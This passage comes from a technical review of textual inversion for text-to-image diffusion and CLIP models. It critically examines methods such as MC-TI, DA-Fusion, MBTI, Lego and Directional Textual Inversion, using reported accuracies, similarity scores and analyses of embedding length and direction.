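Wang and colleagues then continued training with a second loss, and call the result multi-class textual inversion (MC-TI). At each step, the program draws one training photograph from each of the K classes and computes their CLIP image vectors f_1 … f_K. If g_k is the text vector for the prompt with class k's embedding, the probability that the prompt belongs with class j is

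P(j | g_k) = exp(s · cos(g_k, f_j)) / Σ_i exp(s · cos(g_k, f_i))

where s = 10 sharpens the differences. The additional loss is −log P(k | g_k), which falls as the prompt moves closer to photographs of its own class than to those of the others. The total loss is the sum of this and the denoising loss. After 3,000 steps of ordinary textual inversion, only 100 more steps with both losses produced these accuracies, in per cent:

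| Dataset (classes) | Textual inversion, 16 photographs | MC-TI, 1 photograph | MC-TI, 16 photographs | CLIP image vectors, 16 photographs | CLIP with class names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets (37) | 50.7 | 65.2 | 91.7 | 73.8 | 93.5 |
| Flowers (102) | 40.9 | 80.3 | 95.9 | 73.9 | 78.7 |
| Aircraft (100) | 16.3 | 24.9 | 49.2 | 40.6 | 36.1 |
| Satellite images (10) | 13.6 | 60.1 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 59.9 |
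| ImageNet (1,000) | 35.0 | 41.3 | 74.8 | 58.9 | 75.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 40.0 | 56.3 | 82.0 | 70.2 | 77.8 |

MC-TI recognizes classes better on average with one photograph per class than ordinary textual inversion does with 16. A single token embedding can therefore hold far more information for telling classes apart than training with the denoising loss puts into it.

The added loss trains the embeddings on the same kind of cosine that later decides the class, so the 82.0 per cent does not measure what textual inversion itself learns. The test photographs were new, so the embeddings did generalise. But when Wang and colleagues dropped the denoising loss and trained with the added loss alone, accuracy on Pets with five photographs per class was still 83.7 per cent, compared with 88.7 for the full method. Most of the ability to recognise breeds came from the added loss, and learning to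 generate them contributed about five points.

For Pets with 16 photographs, recognition accuracy rose from 50.7 per cent with textual inversion to 91.7 per cent with MC-TI, while the CLIP similarity between generated and training images rose only from 80.5 to 81.1 per cent. Wang and colleagues also report small differences in CLIP similarity on most of the other datasets. An oracle classifier for breeds might have found a larger difference between the generated images, because CLIP similarity registers fine detail poorly. Still, two sets of embeddings can have nearly the same similarity scores and differ greatly in how well they separate the concepts.

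### Training a classifier on generated images

Experimenters can also test recognition indirectly by generating images from the class embeddings, training a separate classifier on those images, and measuring its accuracy on real photographs. If the images show what distinguishes the classes, the classifier's accuracy should improve.

If a classifier trained on generated images has low accuracy on real photographs, that is weak evidence against the embedding used to generate the images. Li and colleagues trained a classifier only on images that Stable Diffusion generated from class names, and it recognised 22.1 per cent of the flower photographs. Stable Diffusion itself recognised 66.3 per cent from the same names by denoising error. Li and colleagues think the classifier learned to rely on features of generated images that real photographs don't share.

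Most experimenters mix generated images with real ones, as Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2023) did in *Effective Data Augmentation With Diffusion Models*. Their method, DA-Fusion, uses textual inversion to learn one embedding per class, starting from a value unrelated to the class. It then adds noise to a real training photograph, rather than starting from pure noise, and the model removes the noise with the prompt "a photo of a S∗". The amount of noise varies at random, so some images stay close to the original and others change a lot. Each photograph yields ten variants, and the classifier trains on real and generated images in equal proportion.

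Trabucco and colleagues worried that such gains might come from what Stable Diffusion had already learned in training. A model trained on thousands of pictures of boats can pass on what it learned to a classifier that was supposed to learn from a few photographs. They tested two precautions on PascalVOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs. DA-Fusion raised accuracy over ordinary rotations and flips by up to 10 points when they only kept the class name out of the prompt, but by at most 5 points when they first altered the model to erase what it had learned about the classes. They conclude that part of the larger gain came from the model's earlier training.

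Even the smaller gain may include some of that knowledge. The classes were erased with ESD, which works through the class name, and Shin and colleagues' experiments with nudity suggest that a learned vector can make a model draw content it no longer draws when prompted in words. Leafy spurge, an invasive weed photographed from drones, is less affected by this problem, because a search of images like those used to train the model found no aerial views of it. The gain for leafy spurge was about 1 point, according to *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024).

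The edited photographs also make it harder to attribute the results to the embedding, because a lightly edited picture of a boat still shows a boat whatever the vector encodes. Real Guidance, an earlier method, edits photographs in a similar way but without a learned embedding. On the model with erased classes, it did no better than rotations and flips, even though its prompts contained the class names, so DA-Fusion's advantage there is probably due in part to the embeddings. Some of the advantage comes from varying the amount of noise, which Real Guidance does not do.

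### Pushing similar classes apart

Small differences matter most for fine-grained classes, such as species of flower. *MBTI*, presented at the WACV computer vision conference in 2026, addresses the overlap between the embeddings of such classes. Like MC-TI, it uses the other classes during training, but it compares embeddings with each other rather than prompts with photographs. While learning a new class, it selects embeddings of other classes and increases their distance from the new one. If the embeddings for two iris species both encode purple petals and green leaves, this favours features that differ, perhaps the shape of the pistils. However, two distant embeddings can still produce similar pictures.

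The supplement to *MBTI* tests this on 102 kinds of flower with DeiT, a transformer classifier. Each entry is the accuracy on real photographs:

| Photographs per class | No generated images | Real Guidance | DA-Fusion | MBTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.473 | 0.492 | 0.463 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.638 | 0.643 | 0.640 | 0.648 |
| 4 | 0.762 | 0.765 | 0.758 | 0.786 |
| 8 | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.846 | 0.857 |

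DA-Fusion's images slightly lowered accuracy in three of the four rows. A classifier can learn the wrong boundary between two species from a picture that blends them under one label, so ordinary textual inversion may lower accuracy here even when every picture clearly shows a flower. MBTI raised accuracy by 2.7 points with one photograph per class and by 0.5 points with eight.

Gains of this size can matter because a large improvement on a few species looks small when averaged over all 102. If better embeddings raised accuracy from 40 to 65 per cent on ten species with close lookalikes, the overall average would rise by only about 2.5 points. With four photographs per class, MBTI's gain of 2.4 points removes a tenth of the remaining errors. The table gives only averages, so it is unknown whether the gains fall on the lookalikes.

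The table also has no error bars. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on flowers, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 0.9 points, so the gain of 0.5 could easily be due to chance. With one photograph per class, Real Guidance gains 1.9 points without any learned embedding, which leaves only 0.8 points that could come from MBTI's vectors.

MBTI's gains are larger on two sets of car photographs, which also reduce the problem of prior knowledge. One set contains cars released after 2023, so Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, cannot have been trained on them. With four photographs per class, MBTI raised accuracy from 0.507 to 0.545 on that set, and from 0.347 to 0.411 on a set of recent BMWs. But each set has only ten classes of ten photographs, so at most 60 remained for testing, and the gains amount to about two photographs on the first set and four on the second. New cars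 also resemble their predecessors, which were in the model's training data.

### Separating classes by an incidental cue

High accuracy shows that the embeddings differ in some way that helps separate the classes tested, but that difference may not be the concept. Suppose an orange cat always lies on a sofa, a black cat on a bed and a white cat on a lawn. Embeddings that capture only the sofa, the bed and the lawn can identify all three cats perfectly. New photographs of the cats in the same places would not reveal the mistake.

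The background is more likely to affect the result because the denoising error is summed over the whole latent, and the background often fills most of it. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, compared a diffusion classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, which has the same text encoder. The diffusion classifier lost far more accuracy than OpenCLIP when the background of a photograph changed. It was also more easily misled by large objects unrelated to the correct answer.

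Other objects in the picture can also affect the error. For a picture of an orange carrot next to a purple aubergine, a classifier should score "an orange carrot and another object" higher than "a purple carrot and another object". On pictures like this, with objects in their natural colours, Fathi and colleagues' diffusion classifier chose the right colour 21 per cent of the time and the other object's colour 64 per cent. OpenCLIP did worse, at 11 and 87 per cent. These experiments used ordinary words, but a learned embedding is used in the same calculation.

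The choice of classes matters as much as the choice of photographs. A vector learned for beagles that encodes only "animal" still separates beagles from ambulances, and fails only when the candidates include another animal. Losses that push classes apart reward any differences among the training classes, even incidental ones, and the resulting vectors may omit features that all those classes share. If a vector was learned from photographs of an orange cat on a sofa, a more demanding test would include photographs of that cat elsewhere and of a different orange cat on the same sofa.

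## Experiments that vary the training images and the prompt

A test on a finished embedding can show that it contains something besides the cat, but rarely how the extra content got there. Experimenters can find out by controlling the training. They can change the training pictures, for instance by hiding the sofa, to test whether the embedding captures only the concept. They can also change the words around the finished embedding to test whether it captures the concept in a form that other words can modify.

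### Why shared content enters the vector

Whether a vector can lower the denoising loss by encoding the sofa as well as the cat depends on how many of the photographs contain the sofa. Suppose, with invented numbers, that encoding a grey sofa lowers the error by 0.004 on a photograph with the sofa and raises it by 0.002 on one without. The average change over five photographs is then

sofa in all five: −0.004

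sofa in three: (3 · (−0.004) + 2 · 0.002) / 5 = −0.0016

sofa in one: (−0.004 + 4 · 0.002) / 5 = +0.0008

Training moves the vector towards the sofa in the first two cases and away from it in the last. A background can therefore enter the vector without appearing in every photograph. With these numbers, it only has to appear in more than a third of them. The same arithmetic applies to the lighting and to anything that appears alongside the subject, such as the owner's hand.

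### Hiding part of the picture

The most direct remedy is to hide everything in the training images except the concept. *An Image is Worth Multiple Words* (2024) tried this on pictures of a watch, using textual inversion to train some embeddings on the whole pictures and others on copies masked to show only the watch face or only the band. The masked copies produced distinct embeddings, one that generated watch faces and one that generated bands. The watches and the training procedure were the same, so the difference must come from what the masks left visible.

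The evidence consists of example pictures without scores. Masking also gives all the training pictures the same blank surroundings. If the loss includes the blank area, prompts that use the learned vector may produce the object on an empty background.

Masks take work, so the same paper proposes multi-concept prompt learning (MCPL), which uses a sentence instead. The user describes the picture and leaves placeholders for the concepts to be learned, as in "a photo of brown * on a rolling @ at times square". MCPL then trains the vectors for * and @ together on the whole picture. The sentence alone was not enough guidance, because the loss only requires the two vectors to reproduce the picture together. Nothing in it requires * to stand for the bear and @ for the skateboard. Cross-attention maps showed that placeholders often drew attention from the wrong part of the picture.

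The researchers therefore added three constraints. They restricted the loss to locations where the average attention to a placeholder exceeded 0.5. They added a contrastive loss that pushes the vectors for different placeholders apart. They also tied each placeholder to its adjective, because ordinary adjectives such as "brown" already attracted attention from the right region.

To measure the effect, they assembled 1,000 pictures covering 25 concepts, with a mask for every object. The correct vector for an object in a given picture is unknown, so they estimated it by running ordinary textual inversion on the masked object. They then measured how similar the MCPL embeddings were to these estimates. They also cut the generated objects out of their surroundings and measured their similarity to the real ones, using CLIP and two versions of DINO. With all three constraints, MCPL improved on both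 measures.

Scoring single objects avoids a weakness of the usual similarity scores, which rise when the sofa reappears. For MCPL, the placeholder's own cross-attention determines the cut-out, so a vector that also attends to the sofa includes it in the cut-out and probably scores lower. But the reference comes from textual inversion, so a high score means only that the vector resembles what textual inversion learns from the object alone.

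People also noticed the difference in a survey with 41 completed questionnaires. Participants saw a masked original object and chose the closest match from six versions of the method. For natural images, they chose the fully constrained version 54 per cent of the time, and the version with the same placeholders but no constraints 7 per cent. Chance would be about 17 per cent for each version. However, learning got worse as the number of concepts per picture rose from two to five, and MCPL fell further behind Break-A-Scene, a method that uses masks and also changes the model's weights.

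The failures show that the loss does little to determine where one concept ends and another begins. MCPL could separate a running black cat from a sitting white one. But when the researchers described a dog and a cat of similar colour as "a smiling dog" and "an elegant cat", it separated the animals' faces from their bodies. Two vectors can reproduce the picture just as well when one represents the faces and the other the bodies as when each represents one animal.

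### When the companion is part of the object

Most research on learned embeddings concerns objects and styles, but Motamed, Paudel and Van Gool (2023), in *Lego*, set out to learn concepts such as "melted", "closed eyes" and "walking on a rope". Images of these concepts always include a subject, and masking can't separate the two. For example, a mask that hides a melting Rubik's cube also hides the melting.

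To solve this, they give the subject its own placeholder token, S, separate from the concept's placeholder, C, and add pictures in which the concept is absent. For "melted", the training set contains two pictures of an ordinary Rubik's cube with the prompt "photo of a S" and two of a melted one with the prompt "photo of a S that is C". Only S can encode the coloured squares in the ordinary pictures. S then already accounts for those squares in the melted pictures, so there is little benefit to encoding them in C as well. Gal and colleagues had also used a second placeholder for unwanted content, but they had no pictures that showed this content without the concept.

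Lego also allows several vectors per concept, such as one for "frozen" and one for "ice". An additional "context loss" pulls each vector towards synonyms of the intended word and away from its antonyms.

Without the subject token, the training subjects appeared in new pictures. A toy bear that was only supposed to look melted also had features of a Rubik's cube. Training on several subjects didn't prevent this. When the examples included both Rubik's cubes and Woody, the doll from *Toy Story*, the bears had features of both, and some had Woody's eyes. This fits the arithmetic above, because with so few subjects, each is common enough to be worth encoding. Batman with closed eyes looked partly like the cat in the training pictures, and a prompt for a woman walking on a rope produced the figure from the training pictures instead of a woman.

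Giving the object its own token may not be enough by itself to keep it out of images of the learned concept. Motamed and colleagues trained Custom Diffusion on the same pictures, with one embedding for the cube and another for the melting, and the cube still appeared in an image of a melted toy car. Custom Diffusion changes some of the model's weights and lacks the context loss, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

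The evidence for leakage is visual, since the researchers published all 100 images for each version of the method but did not count how many contained the old subject. Publishing every image is still better than showing a few chosen examples. They did measure whether the learned concept appears more reliably than it does from a written description. A question-answering model judged the bear to be frozen in ice in 92 of 200 images made with the Lego method, compared with 55 of 200 made from written prompts. For the seven concepts other than numbers, people preferred the Lego method's image in 60.5 to 84 per cent of pairs. The question-answering test can miss leakage, however, because the example pictures for "frozen in ice" showed a toy Lego figure, and a frozen bear with that figure's hands would also get a "yes".

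The feature that always appears with an object in the training images can also be one of its attributes, such as the red of red berries. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Informed Visual Concept Learning*, trained networks that convert a picture into separate embeddings for properties such as category and colour. Textual inversion uses the same training loss but optimises each vector separately. In one example, the category embedding for red berries encoded the red so strongly that the researchers could not recolour the berries. To reduce this problem, they asked another model, BLIP-2, what colour the object was, and during training they pulled the colour embedding weakly towards the text embedding of the answer (a text anchor). They did the same for the other properties.

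Their scores suggest a more complicated picture than the berry example. When they kept the category embedding and replaced the colour, the CLIP similarity to the new colour was 0.236 with or without the anchors, but the similarity to the category fell from 0.287 to 0.257 without them. When they also replaced the networks with vectors optimised for each image, as in textual inversion, the category similarity fell further, to 0.213, and the colour similarity rose to 0.265. So on average the new colour appeared, but the fruit became harder to recognise. Perhaps the discarded colour vector had held some of the information about the fruit, because the loss doesn't constrain how two vectors trained on one picture divide its content.

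### Putting the embedding beside other words

Even a vector that contains only the cat may work badly in a sentence. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Inversion for Stable Diffusion Models*, start from pictures that should show a learned cat chasing butterflies. The cat looks right, but the butterflies are missing. Patel and colleagues' composition results for textual inversion point to the same weakness.

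Their explanation is that ordinary words appeared in captions with many other words during the model's original training, so the model learned to combine them. To see which concepts combine well, the researchers put pairs of them into prompts and used an object detector to check whether both appeared. The concepts that combined well lay together in one region of the embedding space, which they call the core distribution. Textual inversion never trains its vector in combination with other objects, and its loss makes the vector encode the background too. In their plot, the vector learned for a dog therefore lands outside the core distribution instead of near "dog".

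The learned embeddings had an average entropy 3 per cent higher than ordinary ones, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as information spread over more dimensions. They argue that such a vector is more likely to match the noisy image early in generation. The cat then draws attention away from the butterflies and, over successive steps, can take over the region where they should have appeared.

The researchers observed that the learned concept draws more attention than ordinary words do, but they did not show that higher entropy causes this, and a difference of 3 per cent is small. Other properties of the vector, such as its length, could have the same effect.

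They tested two corrections. The first, semantic inversion, changes the vector. It adds a penalty on the squared distance between the embedding e and the embeddings e_i of a set of general concepts called anchors:

L_anchor = (1/n) Σ_i δ_i ‖e − e_i‖²

Most of the weights δ_i are zero, so the embedding learned for a cat moves towards the embeddings of "cat" and "pet" but not that of "airplane". Training minimises 0.05 times the denoising loss plus 0.95 times this penalty. Gal and colleagues had tried a similar penalty with a single word.

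The other correction, spatial inversion, uses a small network to predict where two objects in a prompt would normally appear. During the first ten denoising steps, the program adjusts the latent rather than the vector, so that the attention to each object's word falls in the predicted place.

The test used "and" to combine ten learned concepts with 80 everyday objects, and produced 16,000 images. The "Detection" column in the table below gives an object detector's estimate of the probability that the requested concepts are present. The other columns are CLIP similarities.

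| Textual inversion | Match with prompt | Detection | Similarity to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.603 | 0.032 | 0.784 |
| Anchors only | 0.645 | 0.121 | 0.762 |
| Attention only | 0.631 | 0.116 | 0.749 |
| Both | 0.702 | 0.284 | 0.732 |

The anchors alone raise the detection score almost fourfold, which supports the idea that the vector's position matters. But correcting the attention alone helps nearly as much, without changing the vector. The uncorrected embedding was therefore usable in at least some of the prompts where it had failed, if it was kept from taking too much attention. The gain from using both corrections together is larger than the sum of their separate gains.

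Even the best score is low, and there is no score for two ordinary words, such as "dog and book", to show what is achievable. DreamBooth without correction reached 0.431. The prompts also made the task easier by including the class name after the placeholder, as in "cat* cat".

The fall in similarity to the training images, from 0.784 to 0.732, is hard to interpret. The cat may look less like the original, but correctly adding a book also makes the picture less similar to a photograph of the cat alone, so some of the fall is expected even when the method works. When the researchers combined two learned concepts, using both corrections together raised the match with the prompt from 0.606 to 0.662 and left image similarity almost unchanged, at 0.656 and 0.658.

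*An Image is Worth Multiple Words* includes a small test suggesting that removing unwanted background from the training pictures is not enough to make an embedding combine with other words. The researchers learned embeddings for a ball and a box separately, from cropped pictures of each, and both reproduced their objects well. A prompt for a green ball on an orange box still gave poor results. Learning both embeddings from the full pictures in one sentence worked better, perhaps because they then had to work together during training. The evidence is limited to example pictures, and the older model used might also struggle with this prompt in ordinary words.

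### A pseudo-word that finds its own picture

The clearest measurement of this difference comes from image retrieval, without a diffusion model. *Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval with Textual Inversion* (Baldrati, Agnolucci and colleagues, 2023) introduced SEARLE, which learns a token embedding, called a pseudo-word, for CLIP's text encoder from a single image. One version optimises each embedding directly, maximising the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for a prompt such as "a photo of S∗", where S∗ is the pseudo-word. SEARLE can then search a collection of images with a sentence that contains S∗.

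The first loss keeps the pseudo-word S∗ faithful to the particular picture, and a second loss, used for regularisation, keeps it usable in longer sentences. CLIP assigns likely class names to the image, such as "dog". A small language model continues the phrase "a photo of dog" into a longer sentence, and S∗ replaces "dog" in a copy of that sentence. Training then brings CLIP's vectors for the two sentences closer together, so that S∗ behaves like "dog" in a sentence.

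The researchers ran two tests on CIRR, a set of everyday photographs. In the first, they used the query "a photo of S∗" to search for the image from which S∗ was learned. In the second, the query also included an instruction describing a change, and they searched for a different image that matched both S∗ and the instruction. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the right image came first.

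| Regularisation | Own image | Image matching the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.72 | 19.30 |
| Short prompt with a random word | 99.03 | 21.09 |
| Short prompt with the class name | 99.58 | 21.63 |
| Generated sentence with the class name | 99.81 | 23.54 |

Every version finds its own image more than 99 per cent of the time, so this test can't distinguish between them. The test is easy because training optimised nearly the same cosine that the search uses. When an instruction is added, the regularised pseudo-word scores 4.24 points higher than the unregularised one. More than a third of that gain appears even when the regularisation uses a random word, which cannot add correct information about the image. This fits Baldrati and colleagues' explanation that unregularised training pushes the vector into sparse regions of the embedding space, unlike those CLIP encountered in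 training.

The absolute scores on CIRR are hard to interpret because many of its instructions describe the target well enough without the reference picture. Results on FashionIQ, a set of clothing photographs, show more clearly that a bad pseudo-word can make a search worse. Using only the instruction, the search placed the right item among the first ten results for 18.70 per cent of queries. Adding a regularised pseudo-word raised this to 22.44 per cent, but adding an unregularised one lowered it to 17.86 per cent, even though the unregularised vector had captured its picture almost perfectly by the other test.

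These figures don't apply directly to diffusion models, which use a denoising loss instead of the cosine and receive the text through cross-attention. But Stable Diffusion 1.x also uses a CLIP text encoder, so the same kind of failure could occur there, before the text reaches the UNet.

An embedding can also have the opposite fault. It might encode both the cat and the sofa yet still combine easily with "wearing a red hat", as the ordinary phrase "a cat on a sofa" does. To separate the two faults, an experimenter could train embeddings with the sofa visible and with it masked, in each case with and without anchors, and then count the cats, hats and sofas in images generated from the same prompts.

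## Analysis of the vector itself

Generated images and search results depend on the whole model as well as the embedding. An experimenter can also inspect the embedding alone by comparing its 768 numbers with those of ordinary words. If the vector lies where a word for the concept would lie, the experimenter might be able to check, without generating any images, whether an embedding learned from photos of a cat also encodes the grey sofa in them.

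### Length and direction

An embedding e has a length m and a direction v, so that e = m · v with ‖v‖ = 1. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, whereas Euclidean distance also depends on their lengths:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 ‖a‖ ‖b‖ cos(a, b)

The choice between them matters a great deal. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* lists the tokens closest to "apple" by each measure:

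| Rank | By cosine similarity | By Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | apples | an invisible formatting character |
| 2 | fruit | altrin |
| 3 | peach | lestwe |
| 4 | pear | heartnews |
| 5 | egg | samanthaprabhu |

For example, suppose the embeddings of "apple" and "pear" both have length 0.4 and a cosine similarity of 0.4, while a rare token's embedding has length 0.2 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with "apple". The squared distance from "apple" is then 0.192 for "pear" and 0.184 for the rare token, so the rare token is closer just because its embedding is shorter.

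The paper gives similar lists for "study" and "writing" and concludes that an embedding's direction encodes most of a word's meaning. Three words are a small sample, but the researchers also found that moderate changes to an embedding's length hardly affected the pictures.

Textual inversion changes both the length and direction of an embedding. Ordinary token embeddings have a length of about 0.4, while learned ones often exceed 20. At that length, Euclidean distance is useless for finding neighbours because every ordinary word is about 20 away. In the paper's plot, the direction of an embedding trained on a cat moves away from both "cat" and "kitten", a change called semantic drift. Some drift is necessary because a vector for one particular cat has to differ from the word for all cats, but the plot can't show how much of the drift was necessary.

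Perera, Trager and colleagues at Amazon (2025) found the same two changes in *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models*. They trained embeddings for a teapot and compared them with the embeddings of words that can describe teapots, such as "black", "blue" and "ceramic". The learned embeddings were on average more than 50 times as long as the word embeddings and had low cosine similarity to them. Prompts that put the teapot on a beach and on a sink gave nearly the same picture. The group measured the length ratio in Stable Diffusion with CLIP's frozen ViT-L/14 text encoder. Embeddings may behave differently in Gal and colleagues' original model, which had a different encoder.

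Much of the extra length probably comes from the optimiser. AdamW, the usual choice for textual inversion, changes each number by roughly the learning rate at every step, even when the gradient is small. With a learning rate of 0.005 and 768 numbers, one step can move the vector by 0.005 · √768 ≈ 0.14, a third of the length of an ordinary word's vector. About 145 such steps in the same direction would bring the vector to a length of 20, and the denoising loss has no term that limits its length. This fits Gal and colleagues' finding that a much lower learning rate keeps embeddings close to those of ordinary words.

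### What a long vector does in the text encoder

CLIP's text encoder is a pre-norm transformer. Each of its blocks first normalises its input, then processes the result, and finally adds the output to the original input:

x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + F_ℓ(Norm(x_ℓ))

Norm rescales every vector to the same size, so the output of F_ℓ has a maximum length B_ℓ, however long x_ℓ is. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* derives two consequences for a long learned vector.

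One concerns word order. The encoder's input is m · v + p, where p marks the position in the prompt. Because Norm removes overall scale,

Norm(m · v + p) = Norm(v + p/m)

and the influence of p shrinks in proportion to 1/m. A vector 50 times longer than usual therefore enters the first block with about a fiftieth of the usual information about its position.

The other concerns everything the later blocks add, including what the token takes in from earlier words. Adding a vector of length at most B_ℓ to a longer one can turn it by no more than

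arcsin(B_ℓ / ‖x_ℓ‖)

If block ℓ could add a vector of length at most B_ℓ = 5, it could turn a vector of length 20 by at most 14.5 degrees, but could leave one of length 0.4 pointing in any direction. For the longer vector, the encoder's output for S∗ would be much the same in "an oil painting of S∗" as in "a photo of S∗".

The researchers tested both predictions. They trained a small classifier to infer a token's position from the first normalised vector, and it was always right for ordinary embeddings. Its accuracy dropped quickly when they lengthened an embedding beyond its natural scale, and was close to zero for textual inversion embeddings. They also measured how far each block turned the learned token's vector. The average rotation was 21.33 degrees for textual inversion and 33.52 degrees for embeddings of ordinary length.

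These results support a weaker version of the argument. The paper describes the blocks as leaving a long vector nearly unchanged, but a turn of 21 degrees per block is substantial. The position classifier seems to have been trained on vectors of ordinary length, so it may have failed on long ones because they differed from its training data, even if they still contained some information about position.

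The proof also does not fully account for the fault it is meant to explain. In one of the paper's examples, "A painting of <dog> wearing a santa hat", the model may draw the dog without the hat. CLIP's encoder passes information only forwards, so the dog's token would receive nothing from "santa hat" even if its vector were short. Later tokens do receive information from the dog's token, but only after normalisation has removed its length. The proof therefore explains why "a painting of" has little effect on the learned token, but the missing hat needs a further cause. This may be the vector's direction or the share of cross-attention it receives, which Zhang and colleagues found to be unusually large.

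### Training only the direction

The proposed remedy, Directional Textual Inversion (DTI), fixes m at the average length of the vocabulary's embeddings and trains only v. It starts v at the direction μ of a class word such as "dog". In each training step, the program

1. computes the gradient g of the denoising loss with respect to v,
2. subtracts κμ from g, which pulls v slightly towards the class word,
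3. removes the part of g that points along v, leaving g − (g · v)v,
4. scales g to length one, sets v ← v − ηg, and divides v by its length.

The pull in step 2 comes from a prior that makes directions near μ more probable, p(v) ∝ exp(κ μ · v). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the analogue of the normal distribution on a sphere. Its negative logarithm is −κ μ · v plus a constant, so its gradient is constant and takes almost no computation.

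Variants of the method on SDXL show how much length and drift each contribute:

| Version | Subject | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 0.561 | 0.292 |
| Average length, no pull | 0.507 | 0.436 |
| Average length, standard pull (DTI) | 0.450 | 0.522 |
| Average length, pull five times as strong | 0.278 | 0.688 |
| Length 5.0, standard pull | 0.383 | 0.373 |
| Shortest length in the vocabulary, standard pull | 0.030 | 0.074 |

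Fixing the length raises the text score by 0.144 and lowers the subject score by 0.054. Adding the pull raises the text score by another 0.086 and lowers the subject score by another 0.057. Length therefore seems to do more harm than drift, although the optimiser also changes in the first comparison.

The vector learned by ordinary textual inversion depends on its length as well as its direction, since shortening it after training reduced its subject score by more than half. Training had presumably found a direction that worked only at the inflated length. It is fair to say that direction carries the meaning of ordinary words, and perhaps of vectors trained at ordinary length. But cosine similarity ignores length, so using it to find the words nearest to a textual inversion vector leaves out part of what makes the vector work.

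The class word also matters. In one test, the vision-language model Qwen-VL replaced the dataset's class names with one or two words it chose to describe the photographs. DTI's text score on SDXL fell from 0.522 to 0.391, while its subject score rose to 0.520. The change roughly halved DTI's lead in text score over textual inversion with the same words, though the paper calls the effect modest.

DTI's benefit is clearer on SANA than on the older Stable Diffusion models. On SANA, DTI matched the text prompt better and reproduced the subject almost as well. On the older models, the paper compares DTI with P+, with NeTI, which uses a network to produce the embeddings, and with CoRe, which regularises the embedding through the words around it.

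| Method | SD 1.5, subject | SD 1.5, text | SD 2.1, subject | SD 2.1, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P+ | 0.273 | 0.719 | 0.238 | 0.663 |
| NeTI | 0.408 | 0.579 | 0.565 | 0.517 |
| CoRe | 0.340 | 0.661 | 0.357 | 0.654 |
| DTI | 0.418 | 0.554 | 0.469 | 0.568 |

The researchers say DTI balances the two scores best. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 it has the highest subject score and the lowest text score, and on 2.1 it is in the middle on both. So a user who cares more about one score might reasonably choose another method.

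Moving step by step along the sphere from the DTI vector for a dog to the one for a teapot gradually changed the pictures from one into the other. With textual inversion, the intermediate pictures were often incoherent, even when both vectors had the same length. These are chosen examples, but they suggest that the space between DTI vectors is usable too. Published examples also show that DTI has trouble with "a purple S∗" and "a cube shaped S∗", so an ordinary length doesn't guarantee that other words can modify the concept.

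Perera and colleagues tried a different constraint. Their textual inversion embedding was useless for recognition: when the choice was between "teapot" and "S∗ teapot", CLIP assigned every photograph to "teapot", including those of the learned one. They added a small classification loss, which solved this and also made the vector much shorter. Its similarity to the descriptive words stayed low, though, so the vector could have a more normal length and still not resemble any relevant word. They then restricted the embedding e to a subspace spanned by those words:

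e ← P(e − μ_w) + μ_w

Here μ_w is the mean of the word embeddings, and P projects onto the main directions in which they vary. With this restriction, the vector's length was within the ordinary range and the similarity was much higher. The higher similarity follows largely from the restriction itself. The more interesting result is that the teapot's background began to change with the prompt in the published examples.

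### Semantic collapse during training

DTI compares finished vectors. *Mitigating Semantic Collapsing Problem in Generative Personalization with Test-Time Embedding Adjustment* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, June 2025) measures an embedding during training. The embedding started from the word "man" and was trained on 16 photographs of one actor. A language model wrote 200 sentences on varied topics, each containing "man". The researchers encoded every sentence twice, once with "man" and once with S∗, and repeated this as training went on.

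The two sets of encodings moved steadily apart. This alone is weak evidence, because a particular man is not the same as "man". But the encodings of the 200 sentences with S∗ also became more similar to one another, despite their unrelated topics, and moved closer to those of plain prompts such as "a portrait of a S∗". The encoding of a detailed sentence thus approaches that of S∗ alone, which the researchers call semantic collapse.

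The images changed in the same way. As training went on, they became more similar to the photographs but matched the rest of the prompt, such as "holding a cat", less well. For some prompts, the change was partly an improvement. Early in training, a prompt about a man writing in a red notebook often produced a picture dominated by the scene, and later the man became more prominent.

Meanwhile, the vector for S∗ grew far longer than those for "man", "woman" or "person", approaching the length of the special tokens that mark the start and end of a prompt, and its cosine similarity to "man" dropped sharply. Bui and colleagues conclude that unrestricted changes in length and direction cause the collapse, but their measurements, made for one face, show only that the changes and the collapse occurred together.

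Their correction is a better test of the cause, because it changes the finished vector without any retraining. Let θ be the angle between the learned vector and the ordinary word. The program rescales both to β times the word's length, giving ṽ and c̃, and then rotates the first towards the second by a fraction α of the angle:

v′ = [sin((1 − α)θ) · ṽ + sin(αθ) · c̃] / sin θ

With α = 0.2, β = 1.5 and an angle of 80 degrees, the new vector is one and a half times as long as "man" and 64 degrees away from it instead of 80.

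For textual inversion, the CLIP score for how well images matched the whole prompt rose by 0.64 points on nine objects and 0.57 on ten faces, on a scale of 100. Similarity to the training photographs fell by 2.34 and 2.41 points. These changes are in the expected direction but small, given that the researchers attribute the fault entirely to the vector's length and direction. Correcting the vector after training may be too late, as with the shortened vectors in the DTI experiment.

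The rotation improved DreamBooth's results more, raising the match with the prompt by 1.87 points and image similarity by 4.57 on the nine objects. Because DreamBooth does not change the token table, the researchers applied the rotation to the text encoder's outputs.

The same correction shows that an encoding can lie far from ordinary words and still contain the concept. Anti-DreamBooth is a privacy tool that adds invisible noise to personal photographs, so that a DreamBooth model trained on them produces distorted faces. Bui and colleagues found that this noise pushed the encoded prompts further from their ordinary counterparts. Rotating the encoded prompts back made the faces less distorted and more like the person the tool was meant to protect. The evidence is a set of example pictures, but the person's appearance could not have returned if training had failed to store it.

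### Detecting a concept from the embedding file

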